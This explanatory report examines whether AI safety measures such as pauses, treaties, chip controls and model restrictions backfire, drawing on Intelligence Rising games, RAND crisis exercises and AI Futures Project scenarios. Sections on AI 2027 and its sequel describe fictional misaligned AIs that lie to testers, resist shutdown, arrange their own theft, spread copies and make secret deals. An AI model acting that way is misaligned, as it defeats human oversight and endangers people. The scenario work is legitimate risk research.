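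The facilitators still favour arrangements for sharing safety research, even if some companies and states exploit them. Teams often ended a game with very different levels of safety knowledge. Some had kept their findings secret for fear of revealing how their systems worked, while others had ignored published research or had no time to adapt it. Sharing research narrows that gap, and the risk to everyone falls if a careless company uses what others have learned about safety.

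Openness about AI research in general had a less encouraging record, since a race between the companies almost always developed when all research was public. Transparency could backfire by showing each company how close its competitors are, but these games are weak evidence of that, because companies also raced in secret and the designers had built the game so that companies would pull ahead unless governments acted.

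### State takeovers and chip shortages

Governments could also go beyond persuasion and nationalise AI companies. The facilitators found that this was the most effective way to coordinate the development of safe systems, especially alongside an international agreement. Chinese teams could do it easily and often worked with their company as a single actor from the start. American teams that tried it faced extra dice rolls, which represented opposition in Congress or legal challenges from the company, and they usually ended up with a partnership. The company then often kept the final decision on deployment, while the government provided military protection.

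A government takeover of a company can also frighten other countries. In one of the study's examples, China nationalises Baidu and gains enough cyber power for a decisive advantage. If China did this to impose stricter safety rules, the United States would still see a rival that had suddenly become much more dangerous, and an American attack in response would be backfire. But governments in the games often took over companies to compete, so the attacks that followed can't all count as reactions to safety policy.

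The same caution applies to computer chips. Cutting off a rival's supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and created instability and mistrust. In around a third of the most recent games, China used its military to seize the factories in Taiwan that made most of the advanced chips, mainly because it needed computing power. Players made these moves to gain an advantage, but the moves do suggest that players will go to war over chips. Anyone proposing to limit the supply for safety reasons would have to consider that risk.

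### Pausing before the last step, and refusing to wait after it

The facilitators' most favourable finding was that pausing development before AGI or CAIS often prevented catastrophe, because it gave players time to verify that their systems were safe. Cooperation between states had similar benefits, whether players shared research findings, coordinated their safety work or adopted common regulation. In these games, any hostile reactions were too weak to cancel the gain.

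Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that such caution is "perhaps less realistic". They do not say how many games included a pause, and since few produced an agreement to slow down, "often" may refer to a small number of games. The players in those games may also have differed from the rest, since people who trust one another enough to stop together would probably have had a safer game even without a formal pause. The finding counts against the idea that pauses generally backfire, but it doesn't show how much of the safety came from the pause.

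Teams' behaviour changed completely once they had a radically transformative system ready. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered them the option to delay deployment. No team chose to delay because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew the dangers well and had argued for safety earlier in the game. In the published playthrough, China did spend years on safety checks before full deployment, but by then it had a decisive advantage and no competitor threatened it.

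No team accepted the offer, so the games contain no reactions to a last-minute delay and cannot show whether one would backfire. They do show when players were willing to be cautious. Waiting at the end risks more than the progress lost in an early pause, because a rival who is about to finish may win. Waiting was also harder because the game was nearly over and rewarded the first team to deploy safely.

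A pause might also change how many teams reach radically transformative AI. More than one team often reached it on the final turn, and the facilitator then rolled separately for the safety of each system. One unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. If each system has a two-in-three chance of being safe, a pause that lets a second team catch up without making either system safer would raise the risk of disaster from 1/3 to 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or by about 22 percentage points. The pause would reduce the risk only if it raised each system's chance of being safe above about 82%, because 0.82² is roughly 2/3. Even in games where everyone kept an agreement to wait until they could verify safety with very high confidence, the facilitators typically still rolled a die to decide the ending.

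## What officials chose in RAND's crisis exercises

In Intelligence Rising, players can break the treaties they sign with each other. RAND's exercises on advanced AI put everyone in the same government. Participants hear about a crisis, argue over what their leaders should do, and then hear how the crisis has developed. Many are serving or former officials, so the exercises give a fairly direct view of how a government might handle a shock from AI. Some of the participants' reactions could make another country's safety move backfire.

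### Two hours on the Principals Committee

RAND calls the method "The Day After" and first used it to study nuclear proliferation and related intelligence questions. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six later sessions, held between January and June 1995, about a cyber conflict in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia. The AI version is part of Infinite Potential, a programme run by RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. In these exercises, AGI roughly means an AI that matches people at every intellectual task, though experts dispute the definition.

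*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes sessions in which 10 to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. They usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting. Each participant speaks for an assigned department but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has led it.

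In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public news about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much the same as today's. Participants ask questions, discuss courses of action that their fictional staff have prepared, and recommend what the president should do. In the second turn, the expert returns with more news, usually bad, and the group repeats these steps. The facilitator then asks participants to reconsider their first choices. Some groups also "backcast", working out what the government could have done beforehand to prevent or soften the crisis.

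The designers write both turns in advance, so a group that recommends sabotaging a Chinese data centre receives the same second briefing as one that recommends phoning Beijing. Strictly speaking, these are tabletop exercises rather than wargames, although RAND often calls them games.

A dedicated notetaker records each discussion. Analysts who watched the sessions compare the notes from all the runs of a scenario and write an after-action report. The notes let the analysts say that something happened in all four runs, or in two of them, which the Intelligence Rising facilitators could rarely do from memory. But the notetakers also list capabilities that participants only implied they wanted, so some of the reported wishes are interpretations. The runs of Robot Insurgency were also not exact repeats, because the organisers adjusted the scenario and the options slightly between them.

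RAND designed the exercises to find out which judgements officials struggle to make in an AI crisis, what capabilities they wish they had, and which plans, or "playbooks", someone should write now. Smith and colleagues think American policy on AGI is more likely to develop through crises than through rules made beforehand. RAND's Rich Girven describes the goal as preparedness, not prediction. RAND did not set out to look for backfire, so readers have to pick out examples from discussions about other things.

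By late 2025 the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios. Girven counted more than 1,400 hours of play, equivalent to 13 or 14 people playing for two hours per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. Two of the later reports pool sessions from several scenarios. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 games, and RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 that were held in Europe or had European scenarios. Their scenarios and dates overlap with those of other reports, so adding the totals could count some sessions twice.

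| Exercise | Runs | Participants | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Usually 10–16 per run | China starts a crash programme, then an American company claims AGI |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | Usually 10–16 per run | A Chinese AI system closes security holes, then cyberattacks hit the US and Taiwan |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 in all | A deadly cyberattack turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents |
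| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 in all | An AI-generated virus escapes and others race to make similar weapons |
| German, Dutch and French exercises | 3 | 15–20 per run | Criminals exploit a state-backed model, then an open competitor appears |

### A $200 billion programme and a claim of AGI

Two Moonshots deals most directly with the choice between racing and restraint. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on its six runs. In the first turn, American intelligence learns that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

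Participants disagreed about what would happen if China built AGI first. Those who believed that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. They also took more seriously the options that would help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants often proposed investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

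Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about AI as a threat to humanity recommended speeding up American progress or hindering China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an *entente*, an understanding between the two governments.

Two officials could agree on the chances of winning the race and of causing an accident, and still make opposite recommendations. In a hypothetical example, both think that accelerating adds 20 percentage points to the chance of beating China and 5 points to the chance of a catastrophic accident. Accelerating is then the better choice for anyone who considers losing the race more than a quarter as bad as the accident, since 0.20 × ¼ = 0.05. An official who expects the winner to dominate the world for decades will easily pass that threshold, while one who expects the loser to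 catch up within a few months will not. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether an advantage would last, because so many other judgments depended on it.

The entente is a safety move, and it would backfire if China used it to overtake a United States that had slowed down. No participant played China, so the exercise can't show whether China would do this. But the participants who wanted to accelerate do show how the United States might respond to a Chinese safety move, such as a pause. Officials who believed in a lasting first-mover advantage would have good reason to treat the pause as a chance to pull ahead. They might also doubt that it was real. Participants in Two Moonshots struggled to judge whether the technical claims behind the Chinese timetable and the American company's announcement were true, and a claim to have stopped could be just as hard to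 check.

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry about this belief. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they argue that an all-out race driven by hopes of an enduring first-mover advantage would endanger American security. They recommend making the AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy doesn't limit the pace of AI development, but if it worked, officials would have less to fear from coming second and so less reason to exploit a rival's pause.

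### When better defences look like a threat

A more dangerous reaction appeared in Cyber Surprise, which RAND ran six times in 2025. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a 2026 article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, summarises RAND's report. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system, LING MAO, that can analyse and write code and fix its vulnerabilities. American spies begin to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks as LING MAO closes the holes they were using. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies, and cripple systems in Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but does not rule out a third party or an AI that has escaped its operators' control.

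Many participants favoured escalation. They proposed sabotaging the Chinese system or exploiting the remaining access before it vanished, and some suggested an intelligence operation to obtain the model itself. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They feared a permanent shift in the balance of power and thought that prospect could justify the risk of retaliation. Yet they had little reliable information about what LING MAO could do or how far comparable American models had progressed.

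Closing security holes is a defensive measure that governments worried about AI-assisted hacking would want to take, and it would make their own hospitals and banks safer. But it also puts a deadline on anyone using the holes. Suppose, in invented numbers, that an intelligence agency's access to a rival's network is worth 4 points if used for an attack today and 5 if saved for a future war, so the agency waits. If it then learns that there is a 60% chance of the rival closing the hole first, waiting is worth only 0.4 × 5 = 2, and attacking today becomes the better choice. The repair programme has changed the agency's decision without making it any more hostile.

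Of RAND's American exercises, this one comes closest to showing a backfire, with the participants playing the alarmed rival. The evidence has two weaknesses. A system that finds holes in Chinese software can also find them in American software, so participants were reacting partly to a new weapon. The scenario also includes attacks on the United States, and some participants may simply have wanted to retaliate. A version in which China repairs its networks and there are no attacks would show how much of the aggression came from the repairs.

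### Whether China was to blame

Robot Insurgency also begins with a cyberattack of unknown origin. Attackers take over autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attacks and have spread through computer systems worldwide.

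Smith and colleagues found that participants' recommendations depended on whom they blamed:

- If China had launched the attack, participants considered it an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also deter China from moving in places such as the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If an AI agent had acted alone, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

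A government can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. If the United States wrongly blamed China for a runaway AI's attack and sent warships towards Taiwan, it could lose the partner it most needed against the AI. Participants also said they would lean towards more aggressive action if they were unsure whether more attacks were coming.

All four groups discussed this problem, and after the second briefing all four said that cooperation with China was vital. They wanted the government to set up a private channel to Beijing about rogue AI well before any crisis. But four groups is a small sample. Even if only 60% of such groups would react this way, all four would do so about one time in eight. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and 11 of those attended the same session. The other 33 participants were analysts from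 RAND and elsewhere. The result probably doesn't depend on having officials in the room, since the groups agreed despite their different make-up.

The second briefing identified the culprit, but it also described a greater danger, with AI agents seizing factories and undermining armies and economies, so the change between turns doesn't isolate the effect of attribution. Smith and colleagues suggest that future groups could play the scenario with the ability to trace an attack quickly. Comparing those groups with the original four would show the effect of better attribution more clearly.

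Because blame was uncertain, participants also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But participants checked these measures only against different culprits, not against how other countries might react. In Cyber Surprise, when China was rapidly strengthening its own defences, Americans wanted to strike while they still could. Chinese officials who saw the United States strengthening its defences might reason the same way, especially if they thought it was mobilising.

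### Restricting one model when others exist

In Viral Uplift, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants debated whether to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them. They also had to balance security against scientific and commercial progress. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance, so that the government would detect an outbreak early.

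ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a short digest of the report, draws the stronger conclusion that containing advanced AI capabilities is probably infeasible. According to the digest, participants saw a need for both containment and resilience but consistently favoured resilience, such as more vaccines and other medical countermeasures. Their preference is weak evidence about whether containment could work, because they joined the story after someone had already used AI to make a virus and others were trying to copy it. They might have thought restrictions more promising in a scenario set two years earlier, when only one company could build such a model.

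The scenario also doesn't show restrictions backfiring. They would have backfired only if a terrorist group became more dangerous after switching to an unrestricted model.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which European officials faced a similar switch. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and ran one each with senior policymakers from Germany, the Netherlands and France. The 15 to 20 officials in each session played members of a cabinet. In the first turn, criminals are using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has funded and publicly backed the model's developer.

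Officials found it awkward to act against a company that their own government had promoted. They would have to admit a failure of oversight and face the economic and political consequences of turning against a strategic asset. They also had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on what the company chose to tell them. Shamir and colleagues note, however, that the government could use public funding and contracts as leverage to get more information. Participants' ideas for protecting vulnerable systems included restricting access to the model.

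In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable *open-weight* model with few safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, and the developer can't monitor how people use the copies or recall them. The officials' leverage over FlowGPT's developer is now useless, because criminals no longer need its product.

Whether a restriction on FlowGPT would then backfire depends on how many criminals it drives to the open model and how much more harm they do there. If a share *m* of the blocked criminals move because of the restriction, and each does *h* times as much harm with the open model as with FlowGPT, the restriction increases total harm when m × h is greater than 1. If the lack of safeguards doubles the harm each criminal does, the restriction backfires when more than half of them move. If it adds only 20%, more than five in six would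 have to move.

Criminals who would have switched anyway don't count towards *m*, which makes backfire less likely than it first appears. If the open model is obviously better for committing crimes, most criminals will find it without a government push. The restriction would do damage mainly by driving away people who had stayed with the safer product out of habit or ignorance.

The organisers scripted the release of the open-weight model in the second turn, so the officials' choices in the first turn didn't cause it. The exercises therefore show clearly that a restriction can lose its force when a substitute appears, and how officials cope with that, but not that restricting one developer encourages another to release a dangerous model. To test that, someone would have to play the competitor and decide whether FlowGPT's troubles were a good commercial opportunity.

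### The costs of slowing down alone

The fear of losing ground also affected games that had little to do with weapons or cyberattacks. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put people out of work faster than retraining and unemployment schemes could cope. Adopting AI more slowly would give those schemes time. But players found no easy answer, because they thought a slower country would lose economic and political ground to China, while a country that tried to keep pace might face more unrest at home.

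Some of that lost ground would come directly from the slowdown, and some might come from China speeding up in response. An understanding with Beijing might prevent China from speeding up, but the direct loss would remain as long as China's original plans were faster than America's new ones.

The same RAND report is more explicit about another reaction, that companies may move their money to places with lower taxes or looser rules. It recommends that governments coordinate AI taxes and trade measures to prevent this. Otherwise, a country that taxed AI firms to support displaced workers could lose both the revenue and its authority over the firms. If those firms then took more risks under weaker supervision, the tax would have backfired. The players foresaw this danger, but the games didn't require anyone to establish how many companies would actually leave.

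### A rival who exists only in the script

In all these exercises, the organisers script the rival's actions before the session begins, and participants imagine what it will do next. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, that relied unusually heavily on the script. Players acted as government policymakers while China exploited Americans' anger about lost jobs and AI safety. The campaign began with propaganda and ended in physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

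This scenario suggests that a public warning could backfire, because a government that tells people AI is dangerous may add to the distrust that a foreign power is trying to inflame. RAND reports that players thought hostile messages succeeded because their audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. But nobody played the audience or the Chinese officials deciding whether the campaign was worth the risk, and China runs the campaign in every game, whatever the government has said about AI. The idea is worth investigating, but the seven games give no evidence of how likely it is.

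Knowledgeable participants can't fully make up for the missing opponent. Former national security officials have spent years studying China, and their guesses are probably better than most people's. But Schelling's point that some things would never occur to a planner applies to them too, and they are planning together in one room. When they discuss how Beijing would answer an American proposal, they are doing what the unsuccessful experts did in the forecasting research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong.

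The format could still be useful for studying backfire if the officials played their own government reacting to another country's move. An American group might learn that China has paused its largest training runs, and have to decide whether to join the pause, ignore it or race ahead. Half the groups could receive the same intelligence briefing without the pause. This would cost no more than the existing exercises and would draw on what the participants know best, which is how their own government behaves. But it would cover only the American reaction. To learn how China might respond to an American pause, RAND would need a similar session with people who know the Chinese government from the inside, and few of them are likely to agree to take part.

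RAND has also designed games about relations between states. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes one in which national leaders deal with the arrival of AGI in their societies and its effects on other countries. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes another, Breakwater, which is about attacks meant to stop a rival from reaching AGI first, the reaction that most worried the Intelligence Rising facilitators. Breakwater's designers want to know when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force for this purpose, and how competitors' beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks they will take. RAND has published observations and hypotheses from the early plays. A version of the game in which one side slowed down for safety could help show whether restraint makes such an attack less likely or just makes the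 target easier to hit.

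## Scenarios and games that change one assumption

A safety move that works in one scenario may depend on a condition that its supporters never noticed. Changing a single premise, keeping everything else, and working through the scenario again can reveal that condition. If a pause succeeds when the leading company is nine months ahead and fails when it is one month ahead, anyone recommending the pause needs to know the size of the lead. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit run by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has used both written scenarios and games in this way.

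### Two endings from one vote

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is three to nine months ahead of its domestic competitors. OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its research, and by September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, which make about a year's progress on algorithms every week. Agent-4 is *misaligned*, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to the company. Researchers find worrying signs but no proof, and the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

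A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, the committee keeps using it, the extra safety training doesn't work, and AI eventually takes over and wipes out humanity. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

In the AI Futures Project's slowdown scenario, OpenBrain locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. It also brings in outside experts, who question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies. The company then shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it speeds up research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and by December the American lead is gone.

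The president rescues the strategy by making five trailing American companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. Researchers also build an aligned successor by January, and OpenBrain slowly pulls ahead again.

China's reaction shows how the slowdown could have backfired. Its leaders fear that the enlarged OpenBrain will build a lead they can never close, and they consider going to war unless both countries slow down. America lost its lead because of the pause, which prompted the merger that frightened China. In the story, the two countries' AI systems negotiate a treaty before any war starts. China was preparing to invade Taiwan anyway, so the slowdown did not create all of this danger.

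The endings split over one vote, but they do not isolate its effect because the AI Futures Project wrote them with different aims. The race ending follows what the group found most plausible, while the slowdown ending follows what it thought would most likely leave humans in control. The group says in a footnote that the slowdown ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult position. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a personal essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown relies on wildly optimistic miracles. Readers who agree can still use the slowdown ending as a list of what the strategy needs, including a large reserve of computing power and a solution to misalignment within about three months.

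The scenario drew on its authors' judgement and on tabletop exercises, about 25 of them according to its front page. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives the number as "more than a dozen", with hundreds of participants, and says that the group has run more than 30 in all. Each game takes 8 to 14 people, so 25 games would have 200 to 350 places, which fits "hundreds" better than 12 games would. The games also start from a point in the scenario, so an event's appearance in both does not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

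### Competitors one month behind

The MIRI essay also objected to the idea of a single front-runner. Its author expected the leading American companies to stay close together, partly because researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and thought the resulting race would be a large part of what happens.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores that possibility. It keeps the same dates but gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are one month behind at the start of 2027. The second change is that Agent-4 resists when people try to shut it down. The scenario also makes smaller changes: alignment is slightly easier, the American government is somewhat more competent, and AI systems are better at manipulating people.

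Close competition makes it harder for a company to pause voluntarily. A three-month pause would leave a company with a nine-month lead six months ahead, but it would put a company with a one-month lead two months behind. In the scenario, NeuroMorph discovers that its model knowingly removed a safety check from hospital software and that four patients died as a result. The company raises safety's share of its computing power from 4% to 9%, but it still can't rule out hidden misalignment in its next model. It uses that model internally anyway because OpenBrain is pulling ahead.

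For the government, close competition has the opposite effect. When the evidence against Agent-4 leaks, officials can order OpenBrain to shut it down without leaving the country with only an obsolete model, because Elaris has a model, Elara-3, that is nearly as good and seems more trustworthy. The president orders the shutdown and later transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to go back to an older model and build a new one.

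Having more companies also makes it more likely that at least one gets alignment right and that at least one gets it wrong. If three companies each have an independent 50% chance of building an aligned model, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and the chance that at least one fails is the same. The scenario's author considers the overall effect uncertain, since the aligned systems might contain the misaligned ones or lose to them.

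Agent-4's resistance makes the shutdown much more dangerous. Before the shutdown order, Agent-4 expects the company may discover its plans, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with China's leading model. A safety move can therefore provoke a reaction before anyone announces the move. Agent-4 later spreads copies of itself across the internet and tells dozens of governments that the Americans shut it down because it refused to help them dominate the world.

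The United States threatens sanctions on countries that run Agent-4 and offers others a share of American computing power if they accept inspections. More than a dozen countries refuse, partly because the offer would leave them dependent on Washington. Iran attacks an Elaris data centre with drones, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. The crisis ends in a treaty that at first requires countries to switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power. A secret agreement between the AI systems gives the two misaligned ones three-quarters of the resources in space.

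These severe reactions do not make the shutdown a backfire, since humanity survives, which it doesn't in *AI 2027*'s race ending. A proper comparison would need a third story with close competitors and a resistant Agent-4 that OpenBrain keeps running. It is also hard to say what caused the different outcome, because two premises changed. Within the story, close competition makes Elara-3 available and Agent-4's resistance leads to the theft and the later escape, but the author decided how much each premise mattered.

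Kokotajlo admits that the original slowdown ending was flawed in having Agent-4 accept its fate. He finds the new scenario's sudden treaty a little too fast and optimistic, but takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the group's games. The author had tried two other endings before settling on one much like the original, and couldn't tell whether the resemblance came from a real feature of the problem or from a lack of imagination.

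### Playing the AI

In the group's games, players can change the course of the story. A session lasts four hours. The story begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that can program better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. The organisers chose this point because they think governments are unlikely to take drastic action earlier. According to the AI Futures Project, most games end with superintelligence. Every game includes cyberattacks, China invades Taiwan in some, and a few escalate to a world war.

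Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game with about a dozen players. One played the American president, another the chief of staff, and a third represented everyone working on AI safety. Adler played the AI, which became more capable each round. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, so governments could respond to a discovery much sooner than in Intelligence Rising, where each turn represents two years.

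The AI player rolls dice to determine the AI's goals, which range from good to dangerous and include mixtures of the two. Adler's roll produced an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. The roll comes at the start, unlike the final safety roll in Intelligence Rising, so it affects the whole game. The AI player can lie to the people testing the AI, exploit a quarrel between governments or try to break up a treaty.

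Because the AI's goals are random, players can't assume it is dangerous, but a pause can look essential in one game and a waste of time in the next, depending on a roll made before anyone proposed it. Adler points out that a human player's plans are probably worse than a real superintelligence's, which could make any safety move look more effective than it would be.

### A pause proposed by Washington and by Beijing

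Two of the group's games varied which government wanted to stop AI development, and a player in both published a short comparison. In the first, the American administration was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The American government and companies behaved roughly as players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

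The player's explanation is that what a government will accept in bargaining depends on what it expects to get without a deal. Without one, the United States would probably beat China in the race, though at some risk of an AI takeover. China will therefore accept almost any American offer that gives it a share of the future, while a United States confident of winning has little reason to accept a Chinese offer. In the first game, China tried to get economic partners such as Brazil to support a counterproposal, but they were afraid to oppose the Americans.

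The same proposal to pause AI development can succeed or fail depending on how likely the players think an AI takeover is. In an invented example, an American victory is worth 100 points to the United States and 10 to China, a pause is worth 60 to each, and a takeover is worth nothing to either. If *p* is the chance that the race ends in a takeover rather than an American victory, racing is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) to the United States. The Americans refuse to pause if they put the risk at 10%, because racing is then worth 90 points, but they agree at 50%, when it is worth only 50. The threshold is 40%. Racing is never worth more than 10 points to China, so China prefers the pause at any level of risk, and a deal depends only on what the Americans believe.

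Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more boldly, and wanted to rerun the game with China pushing harder for a deal early on. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time. In the invented example, China could also make racing less attractive to the United States by making an American victory less certain. If the United States thinks the takeover risk is 10%, and China has a chance *q* of stopping the American project, the race is worth 90 × (1 − q) to the Americans. They would prefer the pause if *q* were above one-third.

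Such a threat could easily backfire, because the Americans might hurry to finish or attack first. In the second game, missile strikes destroyed data centres containing much of the world's AI computing power, which made Taiwan's chip factories even more valuable. If the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan produces 5 a month, a month's output adds 5%. If strikes destroy 75 units, the same output adds 20%, so whoever controls the factories can rebuild much faster than anyone else.

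In the second game, a safety move failed for lack of support. The player's account contains no sign that China's wish for a pause made the Americans race harder, so the game isn't evidence of backfire. China could have been ahead in safety and still lost, because the danger came from American systems. The American companies missed the problem because they tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, and this AI sought power while respecting some ethical limits.

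Two games can't establish that Washington's attitude decides whether a pause succeeds. If a pause worked half the time no matter who proposed it, two games would produce a success followed by a failure one time in four. The organisers also changed both governments between the games, making one more cautious and the other less so. To separate the effects of these changes, they would need games in which both governments were cautious, or neither was. The AI's goals came from a random draw and the players may have differed in skill, and a controlled comparison would have to hold both constant. The bargaining argument is more convincing than the two results because it gives a reason to expect the difference and doesn't depend on how these particular people played.

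### A treaty with a hidden competitor

The first game's premise resembles that of *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. Unlike *AI 2027*, it is a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 so that safety research can catch up.

Writing out a plan in this much detail can expose a missing condition. While drafting a scenario, the group wanted the two countries to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman programmer. It then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet, so it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. This also changed what the group thought governments should do now.

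Plan A depends on finding almost all AI chips. Scott Alexander's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If legal data centres keep running, they have about 66 times as much computing power as the missing 1.5%. If legal capacity grows tenfold, the ratio rises above 650. But if a stricter treaty switches off every legal data centre, a secret project using the missing chips becomes the largest in the world. A total halt is safer than Plan A if everyone complies, but anyone who cheats has more to gain.

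This reasoning assumes that a small project stays weak. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic argued that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The hidden 1.5% could then be enough to build it, and inspectors counting chips would be monitoring the wrong thing. The critic therefore wanted to restrict the spread of research findings too. Kokotajlo replied that this would have some benefits but would make it harder for outsiders to judge the risks.

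The AI Futures Project puts a secret project's chance of victory below 10% and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. A reader objected that China would gain from signing and cheating even if the project failed, because the treaty would slow America down. But China would also get that benefit by signing honestly, so it isn't a reason to cheat. A stronger objection is that victory might be valuable enough to justify the risk. With a 10% chance of victory and a 90% chance of getting caught, cheating is worthwhile if victory is worth more than nine times the loss from getting caught. A government that expects the winner to rule the world might well value victory that highly.

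The plan also prepares for the treaty to fail. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, each side could hold switches that disable the other's new computing power. They could also build new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. These measures would limit how far ahead either side could get if the treaty broke down. They might also tempt a nervous government to strike early, since an attack would carry less risk.

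*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, RAND, 2025) describes eight futures that differ in who develops AGI and who gains power from it. RAND's newsletter summary, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), gives three examples. In "Cold War 2", many developers build AGI, and America's rivals, especially China, become stronger. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States pulls ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts development by treaty after a large AI malfunction, then has to deal with secret violations.

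A violated treaty may still be better than no treaty. In an invented example, five companies race openly, and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A treaty stops all five, but one government responds with a secret project that has fewer experts, no outside scrutiny and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. The treaty still reduces the risk by about 11 percentage points. It would backfire only if the secret project's risk were above about 41%.

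### Three moves in three futures

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, offers five futures for scenario planning. A smaller, illustrative table can use the premises that mattered most above. In its first future, one company is nine months ahead, as *AI 2027* allows. In the second, several competitors are a month apart. In the third, the leader is three months ahead of an undiscovered secret project.

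| Safety move | One company is nine months ahead | Competitors are one month behind | A secret project is three months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader pauses alone for three months | It keeps a six-month lead | Others overtake it, and risk rises if they are less careful | The secret project draws level |
| The US and China halt development and inspect data centres | The leader gives up the most and may resist | Companies can stop together without losing their places | The secret project takes the lead if the halt lasts |
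| Companies publish their safety research | Others can use it, but the leader's own safety matters most | All the main developers can use it, and some may speed up | The secret project can use it too |

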